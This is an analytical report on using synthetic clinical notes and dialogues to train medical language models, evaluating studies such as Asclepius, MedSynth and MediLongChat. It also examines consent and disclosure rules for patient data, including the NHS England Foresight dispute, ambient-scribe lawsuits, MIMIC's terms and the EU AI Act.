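To check the style, the team used a model trained on real MIMIC-III summaries. Its perplexity was 71.7 on the original case reports and 4.8 on the synthetic notes rewritten from them, compared with 2.2 on other MIMIC-III summaries and 5.2 on notes from another hospital group. Low perplexity shows only that text is predictable, and standard headings and stock phrases are predictable whoever writes them, so the synthetic notes could score like real ones and still differ from them. The team's printed example spells out "Coronary artery disease" and "Atrial fibrillation", which a doctor would usually abbreviate, and leaves out the patient's raised white blood cell count.

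The team then tested both versions of the model on questions about real notes. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 4. These are the results for the versions with 13 billion parameters:

| Test questions | Trained on synthetic notes | Trained on real notes |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III summaries | 3.36 | 3.48 |
| MIMIC-IV summaries | 3.34 | 3.45 |
| Notes from another hospital group | 3.34 | 3.35 |
| MTSamples, a public set of sample notes | 3.51 | 3.61 |
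| Expanding abbreviations | 3.36 | 3.36 |
| Working out what a word refers to | 3.67 | 3.71 |
| Questions written by clinicians | 3.27 | 3.34 |

The differences are small, but none favors synthetic notes. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained on real notes scored higher on all seven tests, even though it was trained on 57,000 notes and the synthetic-note model on 158,000. When the team cut the synthetic notes to 57,000, the model trained on them did slightly worse.

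Four clinicians also scored answers to the 100 clinician-written questions, giving the synthetic version an average of 3.03 and the real version 3.15 (p = 0.18). Kweon and colleagues concluded that synthetic notes are a viable alternative, though not a complete replacement. But the p-value implies a 95% interval for the difference from about 0.06 points in favor of synthetic notes to 0.30 in favor of real ones.

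The comparison was also unlikely to show a large difference, because GPT-3.5 wrote the fine-tuning questions and answers for both versions and only the notes differed. If the models learned mostly from GPT-3.5's answers, the source of the notes would hardly matter.

### Dialogues written from notes

NoteChat is a set of 207,000 dialogues, each paired with a patient summary from published case reports. Several language models with different roles generate a conversation to fit each summary, with controls on medical logic to reduce invalid output. The summaries are ordinary prose, whereas doctors often write notes in the SOAP format, which has separate sections for what the patient reports, what the doctor finds, the assessment and the plan.

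Rezaie Mianroodi, Rezaie and colleagues (2025), in *MedSynth*, had GPT-4o invent the notes as well:

1. They counted diagnosis codes in 800 million US insurance claims and chose about 2,000 of the most common, with roughly five patients for each.
2. One copy of GPT-4o invented a scenario for each patient, filling in 13 variables.
3. A second copy rejected scenarios that seemed medically wrong or implausible, or that differed from earlier ones for the same code in fewer than four variables.
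4. Other copies wrote a SOAP note from the scenario and moved any misplaced information to the right section.
5. Further copies wrote a dialogue from the note, added small talk and checked that the dialogue included everything in the note.

MedSynth contains 10,035 pairs of dialogues and notes. To test them, the team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to write notes from dialogues and evaluated it on ACI-Bench, a set of acted American visits. Three language models voted on which of two notes was better. The model trained on MedSynth beat one trained on the same number of NoteChat pairs in 95% of comparisons, partly because the NoteChat model did not produce SOAP notes. When the models were trained on only 57 examples each, the MedSynth model also beat one trained on PriMock57's acted consultations in 90% of comparisons.

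But MedSynth had an advantage, because its prompts included examples from ACI-Bench's training set. When both the MedSynth and PriMock57 models were also trained on ACI-Bench's 67 training visits, MedSynth's win rate fell to 57.5%. A model trained on those 67 visits plus all of MedSynth won only 52.5% of comparisons against one trained on the visits alone. All the reported percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests 40 test visits and a result of 21 wins to 19. Adding MedSynth improved the notes' word overlap with the reference notes much more, from 0.37 to 0.54 on a standard measure (ROUGE-1). Models trained on MedSynth alone and NoteChat alone scored 0.51 and 0.43. Because word overlap rose so much while the win rate was barely above half, the benefit of adding MedSynth remains uncertain. One of the three judges was GPT-4o, which had also written MedSynth.

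These experiments compared synthetic dialogue with acted dialogue, so they cannot show whether synthetic dialogue could replace recordings of real patients. A more basic reason to doubt that it could is that a dialogue written from a note can contain only what the note suggests. If GPT-4o wrote a conversation from the note on the woman taking apixaban, she would not mention the tablets she skips, and she might recite her creatinine. A scribe trained on such pairs would get little practice with facts that appear only in the note or only in the dialogue.

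### How researchers judge synthetic text

In *A Typology of Synthetic Datasets for Dialogue Processing in Clinical Contexts*, Bedrick, Doğruöz and Nisioi (2025) searched three databases and narrowed 1,626 papers to 25, or 20 after removing duplicates. They found little theory to guide developers in using synthetic datasets or applying them to new tasks.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what a good synthetic dataset would be. The usual definition, from the US Census Bureau, requires that the new data contain none of the original records, share their relevant statistical properties, and not allow anyone to recover the originals. The relevant properties are fairly clear for a table of ages and blood pressures, but for a conversation they could include vocabulary, turn-taking, politeness and what each speaker leaves unsaid. Simple measures such as perplexity miss most of this.

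Bedrick and colleagues propose describing each dataset by what people did to the text and, separately, what machines did. Either may have left real text alone, altered it or generated new text. For example, people generated ACI-Bench, while machines generated NoteChat's dialogues. Using software to mask the names in a real transcript counts as a machine alteration. The scheme helps because researchers call all three "synthetic", and a good result with one is weak evidence about the others. The scheme does not rank them, or distinguish an improvised conversation from one that a single person wrote.

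*Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) recommends training on synthetic text and testing on real text, but found that few studies do this. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* deliberately used a different design. It had language models reword MIMIC notes, then compared predictors trained and tested on the reworded notes with predictors trained and tested on the originals. This is a fair way to check whether rewording loses information, since differences in style between training and test notes cannot affect the result. But it does not show how well a predictor trained on reworded notes would work on the real notes a hospital would use it on.

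Language models are unreliable judges of medical accuracy. *Synthesis and Evaluation of Long-term History-aware Medical Dialogue* (2026) introduces MediLongChat, a test set of 80 invented patients with 15 to 20 consultations each. Four models scored its medical correctness out of 5. GPT-5 mini gave it 3.80, which indicates frequent problems, while Qwen3-235B gave it 4.95, which indicates almost none.

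Physicians can judge accuracy better, but only for small samples. In *SynDocDis*, Rubinstein and Matos (2026) had a language model write nine discussions between doctors from short descriptions of real cases. Five physicians rated them. Over 98% of ratings for clarity, terminology and listening were good or excellent, compared with 78% for clinical accuracy. The cases were about cancer and liver disease, but the physicians came from various specialties, including ophthalmology, so they may have missed some errors.

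### Objections and replies

One objection to synthetic text is that it is too tidy. In one of the real discussions behind SynDocDis, the doctors all gave the same brief answer, advising against a drug. But the model was prompted to write a "thoughtful, high-value exchange" with challenges and alternative suggestions. A model trained on the result would learn how doctors might talk in a seminar. Developers can ask for more variety or add deliberate mistakes, as Kweon and colleagues did, but the resulting notes may still be cleaner than real ones.

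MediLongChat shows how hard it is to create a realistic patient history. To keep the generator from mixing up visits, its developers gave it only the patient's general profile and the facts of one visit at a time. This prevents some contradictions, but it also gives the patient and doctor little reason to mention earlier visits, which people usually do in follow-up appointments.

Synthetic text can also lose rare cases, even though developers are supposed to be able to generate as many as they like. MediLongChat covers rare diseases and complex combinations of diseases poorly, according to its paper. MedSynth leaves out nearly 53,000 of the 55,000 codes in its insurance data. Every code among the top 2,000 appears in at least 10,000 claims, so none is rare in that sense. Asclepius, by contrast, probably includes few routine visits, because its notes come from case reports.

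A developer could correct these imbalances by requesting notes about different diseases, but the generator can draw only on what its training data contained about them. If the data included just three case reports of a rare disease, 500 generated patients will be variations on those reports.

A model trained on synthetic text may also learn the generator's medical mistakes. Grounding the text in a source helps. When the MediLongChat team removed the reviewed information on diseases and their complications from the first stage of generation, a measure of similarity to the source material fell from 0.64 to 0.44. Kweon and colleagues had clinicians review 50 random samples for each prompt. Even if the clinicians found no errors in the last 50 samples, the true error rate could be as high as about 6%, or more than 9,000 of the 158,000 notes. Rezaie Mianroodi and colleagues warn that they cannot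 guarantee MedSynth's medical correctness.

Synthetic text can also leak information if the generator was trained on real notes or received them in its prompt. Bedrick and colleagues describe DoPaCo, a set of dialogues from a model fine-tuned on real consultations. The consultations could not be shared, but such a model may have memorized parts of them. Using published case reports avoids most of this risk, because the source is already public. *ASCRIBE* (2026), which describes a system for writing notes in Thai, started from real physicians' notes and summarized the synthetic encounters again to prevent leakage. This should remove copied sentences, but a summary can preserve the unusual combination of facts that identifies a patient. Training the generator with differential privacy would reduce the risk, but usually lowers performance.

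### Where synthetic text works, and where it doesn't

The best evidence that synthetic text can replace patient text comes from tasks that involve finding and labeling details in notes. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) compared two Dutch models that detect identifying details. On real hospital notes, the model trained only on synthetic text found 96.1% of these details, and the model trained on hospital notes found 98.9%. On notes from another setting, the model trained on synthetic text did better, with 90.3% against 87.0%, perhaps because it had not learned one hospital's habits. It was worse at classifying the identifiers it found.

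Synthetic text suits this task because the developer can know the right answers in advance. When software puts an invented name into an invented note, it can record the name's position, so nobody has to label it. Small medical errors elsewhere in the note do little harm.

Results for other labeling tasks are similar. In *RadAnnotate* (2026), models trained on synthetic radiology reports usually came within 1 or 2 F1 points of models trained on the same number of real ones.

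Combining synthetic and real text can work better than using either alone, depending on how they are combined. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) reports that synthetic text alone was worse than the available real documents, but training on synthetic text first and real text afterward raised the F1 score from 0.850 to 0.873. Adding 30% synthetic data in *RadAnnotate* slightly lowered scores in three of four categories, and simply mixing synthetic and real text gave inconsistent results in *ASCRIBE*.

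Synthetic notes probably help most when real examples are scarce. *A Multi-Agent Pipeline for Source-Grounded Synthetic Note Generation from Longitudinal Structured EHR* (2026) tested a model on assigning procedure codes to MIMIC notes. Fine-tuning on 100 real notes left its F1 score at 0.048, the same as without fine-tuning. Adding synthetic notes doubled the score to 0.098, still far too low for hospital use.

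A hospital without shareable notes could therefore use synthetic text to build a de-identification tool, to teach a model the format of a note or to prepare it for fine-tuning on a few real examples. It would still need real notes to test the tool or model.

Predicting what will happen to patients, by contrast, requires real records. A readmission label in a real record shows that the patient came back, while one in an invented record reflects only the generator's prediction. MedSynth's equal numbers of examples for each disease would also distort a model's predictions, because the most common of its disease codes appear in over 100 times as many real claims as the least common. Real recordings are necessary for learning what patients say that doctors don't write down.

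## Who may permit training on patient data, and what developers must disclose

A hospital that wants to train a model on real notes or recordings needs permission, and people disagree about who can give it. Many developers and researchers think a public body may approve the use of de-identified records in a secure system, because the results could benefit every patient. Many clinicians and campaigners say that patients gave the information for their care, or for one stated purpose, and that any new purpose needs fresh permission. Both sides have argued their case in full over Foresight, a project in England.

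### Foresight

Foresight predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a language model predicts the next token. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on records from England's National Health Service (NHS). NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports that the data covered about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events, such as admissions, diagnoses and prescriptions, from November 2018 to December 2023. The team's poster, *Foresight-SDE*, gives 51 million patients and 13 billion events. *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) reports that the project used Llama 2. The events were recorded as codes, but the researchers hoped to add clinicians' notes later, so the dispute also matters for clinical text.

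The researchers' main argument is that a model can help all patients only if its training data include them, as lead researcher Chris Tomlinson says in NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*. National data cover minority groups and rare diseases that research often leaves out. Asking 57 million people for consent would weaken this advantage, because those who replied would probably differ from those who didn't.

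The researchers also relied on security. The data and the model stayed inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a computer system that only approved researchers can use. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but could not see the data or the model.

#### The doctors' objection

Some of the records came from general practitioners (GPs), England's family doctors. NHS England had been collecting these records since 2020 under a legal direction for pandemic planning and research. Its *GP Data for Consented Research service* confirms that this direction covers only COVID-19 purposes.

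After the researchers publicized Foresight in May 2025, the joint committee on GP computer systems of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said it had not known that anyone was using the pandemic data to train an AI model. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that the committee asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. RCGP (2025) said that data should not be used "beyond its scope" and that losing patients' trust would undermine any benefit from AI. NHS England paused the project in early June while its data protection officer reviewed it.

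Much depends on whether Foresight was COVID-19 research. The announcement says the model could predict heart attacks, hospital admissions and new diagnoses, which sounds like a general medical model. It also says the work is "currently restricted to Covid-related research". Both statements can be true if the researchers studied heart attacks only as a consequence of COVID-19, but a model trained on tens of thousands of event types could do more. medConfidential, a medical privacy campaign group, alleges that project pages began to stress the restriction only after the outcry.

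#### NHS England's defense

Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) gives NHS England's fullest reply. NHS England said the researchers worked under a data-sharing agreement, which a group representing the GP profession had reviewed, and that NHS staff had to check results before any left the secure environment.

In *Medical Records*, health minister Merron (2025) told Parliament that the agreement was older than NHS England's Advisory Group for Data, the panel that now advises on such requests. The fact that the panel did not advise at the outset therefore does not prove that anyone broke the rules of the time.

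But the agreement covered a whole program of research on COVID-19 and heart disease, of which Foresight was one project. In its complaint to the ICO, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), medConfidential dates the GP reviews to June 2020 and July 2021. Foresight began in 2023. The group searched the published minutes and found no review of a plan to train an AI model. NHS England's statement that GPs reviewed the agreement and the doctors' statement that nobody told them about Foresight can therefore both be true. It remains unresolved whether the 2020 approval of the program covered a kind of project that nobody had described to the reviewers.

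Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a research charity, handled project approvals within the program. According to June 2025 minutes cited in the complaint, NHS England ended this arrangement and sent the charity's pending projects to its own advisory group, which initially did not support most of them. This is evidence that the charity's review was less strict, but it concerns other projects, and the group may have withheld support because applications were incomplete.

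#### The complaint to the regulator

medConfidential also argued that the records were still personal data. De-identification had replaced names and NHS numbers with a code, but the code linked all of a patient's events together. If a woman has had three children, the dates of the births are probably unique to her. Anyone who knows them could find her in the data and read the rest of her history, including diagnoses that have nothing to do with childbirth. Under UK law, as the ICO's guidance states, data that someone has only pseudonymized in this way remain personal data.

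The training can still be lawful, because the law allows some uses of personal data without consent, but the organization in charge must have a lawful basis, tell people what it is doing and keep to compatible purposes. Patients who had opted out are also affected. NHS England did not apply the national opt-out to the pandemic data, which medConfidential accepts as legitimate for pandemic work. If Foresight was not pandemic work, NHS England should have considered the opt-outs again.

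The group said in its complaint that the team could have done the project safely by following the agreed procedures, but objected that nobody had assessed whether the finished model contained patients' data. That concern is reasonable, given what Ronaghi and colleagues extracted from a model trained on family doctors' notes. The cases differ, however, because those notes kept names and dates, and nobody outside NHS England could query Foresight.

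The main public account of the outcome comes from the complainant, medConfidential. Its post *The Adolescent Health Study* says the ICO decided that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller, the organization legally responsible for how the data are used. The complaint against HDR UK, a charity, therefore lost its basis. The post also says that the ICO found the researchers had not followed NHS England's rules, but that it accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a COVID-19 project. The post is openly hostile to HDR UK, and the investigation report does not seem to be public. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (September 2025) records that the regulator had withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight.

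HDR UK researchers and others published a preprint about Foresight in August 2026. It directs people who want access to the data to an HDR UK email address, which medConfidential treats as proof that the charity decided who got access, though an address for inquiries is weak evidence of that. A more serious problem is that NHS England's case study, last edited in July 2025, states that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits", which outsiders could not have checked. According to the preprint, by the time of the pause the researchers had trained several versions, including one on the full dataset, and made initial tests of its predictions about COVID-19 outcomes, but had not yet asked to take any results out of the secure environment.

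#### Where Foresight stands

The project is still paused. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) reports that the researchers have not submitted it for approval under the ordinary procedure. The trained model remained inside NHS England's system when medConfidential complained in 2025.

In February 2026 the government issued new directions that let approved studies use the pandemic GP records for research their participants have consented to. NHS England's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026) names three studies seeking approval: UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England. Each must show that its participants gave explicit consent, or that it has lawful authority to include people who cannot decide for themselves.

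HDR UK's *Linking GP data for consenting research participants is gamechanger* (2026) welcomes the change because GP records contain the earliest signs of many diseases. medConfidential (2026) objects that the government has broken its promise to use the data only for the pandemic, and that ministers can now reuse them as they like. The first objection is fair, since the original direction was limited to COVID-19, but the second goes too far because the new directions require consent. They would not cover Foresight, whose tens of millions of patients never consented.

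The Health Bill, introduced in May 2026, could bring a bigger change by creating a single record for every patient in England. Each GP practice is currently the data controller for its patients' records, so its partners decide what to share, as Ali (2026) explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship*. Ali, a trainee GP, argues that the bill would move control from clinicians to politicians. The bill was not yet law on December 1, when PoliticsHome's *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (2026) called for it to include patients' rights. If it passes and moves control to ministers, GPs may no longer be able to object as data controllers, and patients would depend more on opt-outs.

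### Recorded consultations in the United States

The American disputes concern ambient scribes. In November 2025, a patient sued Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, alleging that his doctor's office used software from Abridge to record a visit without his permission and that his note falsely stated he had agreed. Other suits involve Allegheny Health Network in Pennsylvania and, since November 2026, Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio.

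A complaint is one side's account. A judge who lets a case proceed has decided only that the alleged facts, if true, could amount to a violation. The judge has not found that a hospital recorded anyone unlawfully, let alone that a company trained a model on the recording.

Whether a patient must consent to being recorded depends on state law. California and Pennsylvania generally require everyone in a private conversation to agree to a recording. Ohio generally requires only one participant to agree, and that could be the doctor. A patient in Ohio may therefore need an argument other than lack of consent to the recording, such as wrongful disclosure of medical information to the software company.

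Permission to record is also separate from permission to train. Suppose the 81-year-old woman on apixaban agrees that software may record her visit to help her doctor write the note. The company could delete the audio once the doctor signs the note, keep it for a month to fix errors, or keep a de-identified transcript and train its next model on it. She agreed to the recording without saying which of these she would accept. Under HIPAA, the company may use her information only as its contract with the hospital allows. But if the contract lets the company de-identify the transcript to HIPAA's standard, the law no longer restricts what it does with the result, and it may be able to train on the transcript without asking her.

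In *Ambriz v. Google*, a 2025 case about customer-service calls, a federal judge in California considered whether Google was a separate listener or merely a tool of the businesses that used its software. The judge let the eavesdropping claim proceed because Google was able to use the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its AI models. Under this reasoning, a scribe company whose contract permits training could count as an eavesdropper even if it never trains on patient visits. Other judges have required evidence that the company used the recordings. A hospital can reduce the risk by prohibiting such use in the contract and asking patients about training separately.

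### The terms for MIMIC

Researchers who use MIMIC do not ask its patients for consent. Ethics boards at the hospital and MIT approved the release without it because the records were de-identified and the project did not affect care. The database relies instead on an agreement with each user.

Besides promising not to identify anyone, users agree to:

- use the data only for lawful scientific research
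- keep the data secure and not share access with anyone else, including colleagues who have not signed
- report any detail they find that might identify a patient
- make the code behind their publications available to other researchers

The ban on sharing also covers online AI services, because a researcher who pastes a MIMIC note into an ordinary chatbot sends it to a company that has not signed the agreement. PhysioNet, the MIT-based platform that distributes the data, has therefore told users to choose services that neither retain prompts for training nor let the provider's staff read them.

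PhysioNet treats trained models as potentially sensitive too. It asks anyone sharing a model or dataset derived from MIMIC to do so through PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the original data. The developers of Me-LLaMA did this, as did Kweon and colleagues with Asclepius-R. But anyone can download a popular version of ClinicalBERT, which was trained on MIMIC-III notes, from Hugging Face without signing anything. Lehman and colleagues found little leakage from small models of this kind, but larger ones can memorize more, so the stricter practice makes sense for newer models.

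These terms make the permission to use MIMIC unusually clear. A developer who names the database also tells readers which hospital the notes came from, how its staff de-identified them and what users promised.

### What the law requires developers to reveal

Four sets of rules bear on what developers of medical models must disclose. None requires them to publish the training text.

| Rules | Who must disclose | What they must disclose | Timing |
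|---|---|---|---|
| US health IT certification (HTI-1) | Makers of certified record systems, for predictive tools they supply | How they selected the training data, whom the data represent and how well they fit the intended setting | Applied from January 2025; the health department proposed removing the requirement in December 2025 |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI for public use in California | A summary of sources, size and dates, and whether the data include personal information or synthetic text | Took effect in January 2026 |
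| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | A public summary of training content, on an official template | Applied from August 2025 to new models; older ones have until August 2027 |
| European Health Data Space | Researchers and companies that obtain health data through it | Public results within 18 months of finishing, without personal data | Most of these rules apply from March 2029 |

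The American certification rules come closest to requiring the disclosures a hospital needs. A doctor using a readmission model could look up whether its developer had excluded certain patients from the training data, for example. The information goes to users of the record system, not to patients or the public, and the rules do not require developers to disclose whether patients consented. They also do not cover tools that a hospital builds itself or buys separately.

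California's law requires broader disclosures, but only for systems meant for "members of the public", a term it defines to exclude a hospital's medical staff. A model like Lang1 would probably be exempt if only the hospital's own doctors used it, even though its corpus covers millions of patients. A chatbot that answers patients' questions would be covered. The law requires only a high-level summary, so a developer could disclose that its data include personal information without naming the hospitals that supplied the data.

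The EU AI Act reaches few medical models through its rules on general-purpose ones. The European Commission's guidelines use training computation as a rough test, with a threshold of 10²³ operations. A common estimate of the computation is:

C = 6 · N · T

N is the number of parameters and T is the number of training tokens. For the 1-billion-parameter version of Lang1, this gives 6 × 10⁹ × 314.5 × 10⁹, or about 1.9 × 10²¹, which is roughly a fiftieth of the threshold.

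Someone who adapts an existing model usually takes on these duties only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original computation. EPFL made Meditron by training Llama 2 on a further 48.1 billion tokens, about 2.4% of the two trillion Meta had used. By this test, Meta would have to summarize the web pages it used, but EPFL would not have to summarize the medical papers it added, though it did publish its corpus.

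The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. Their makers must document where the training data came from, how they collected the data and what gaps they found. Most of this documentation goes to regulators and the bodies that certify devices. The rules for medical devices were due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

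The European Health Data Space has more explicit rules on permission than the other three. It lists training and testing AI among the purposes for which a public body may grant access to health records. Users will work in secure environments and may not download personal data. Patients do not have to consent but can opt out, and countries may override the opt-out for certain purposes in the public interest. This is close to the position of Foresight's researchers, but the public body must also approve a stated purpose and publish information about the permits it grants, which might have prevented the English dispute. People could then find out that a model was being trained before its developers announced it.

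### Undisclosed corpora

A developer can release a model openly and disclose little about its training data. Saama released the weights of OpenBioLLM in 2024, and anyone can download and test them. The company described the training data only in general terms, as biomedical text and a custom set of medical instructions, and did not list the documents.

This limits what researchers can learn from the model. OpenBioLLM did no better than its base model on Jia and colleagues' test of clinical shorthand, but outsiders do not know whether its training corpus contained clinical notes, so they cannot tell whether the result is evidence against training on them. They also cannot check whether the corpus contained exam questions, which makes the model's exam scores uncertain too.

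Gaps in the law help explain how this can happen. California's law appears to cover OpenBioLLM, since it applies to fine-tuned models released since 2022, but it requires only a summary of the training data. Saama's fine-tuning probably used too little computation to meet the EU's threshold for disclosure.

Commercial companies disclose even less about some of their data. Google has not named the hospitals that supplied MedGemma's health records or the seller of AMIE's transcripts. Companies have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy, including contracts and the privacy of small clinics, but they could state the terms of permission without naming anyone. For a set of recorded visits, a useful statement would cover the years and kinds of clinic, whether patients agreed to recording and separately to training, how the company de-identified the transcripts, and whether software had rewritten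 them. A patient still could not confirm that her own visit was included, but she could find out whether anyone had asked the recorded patients for permission.
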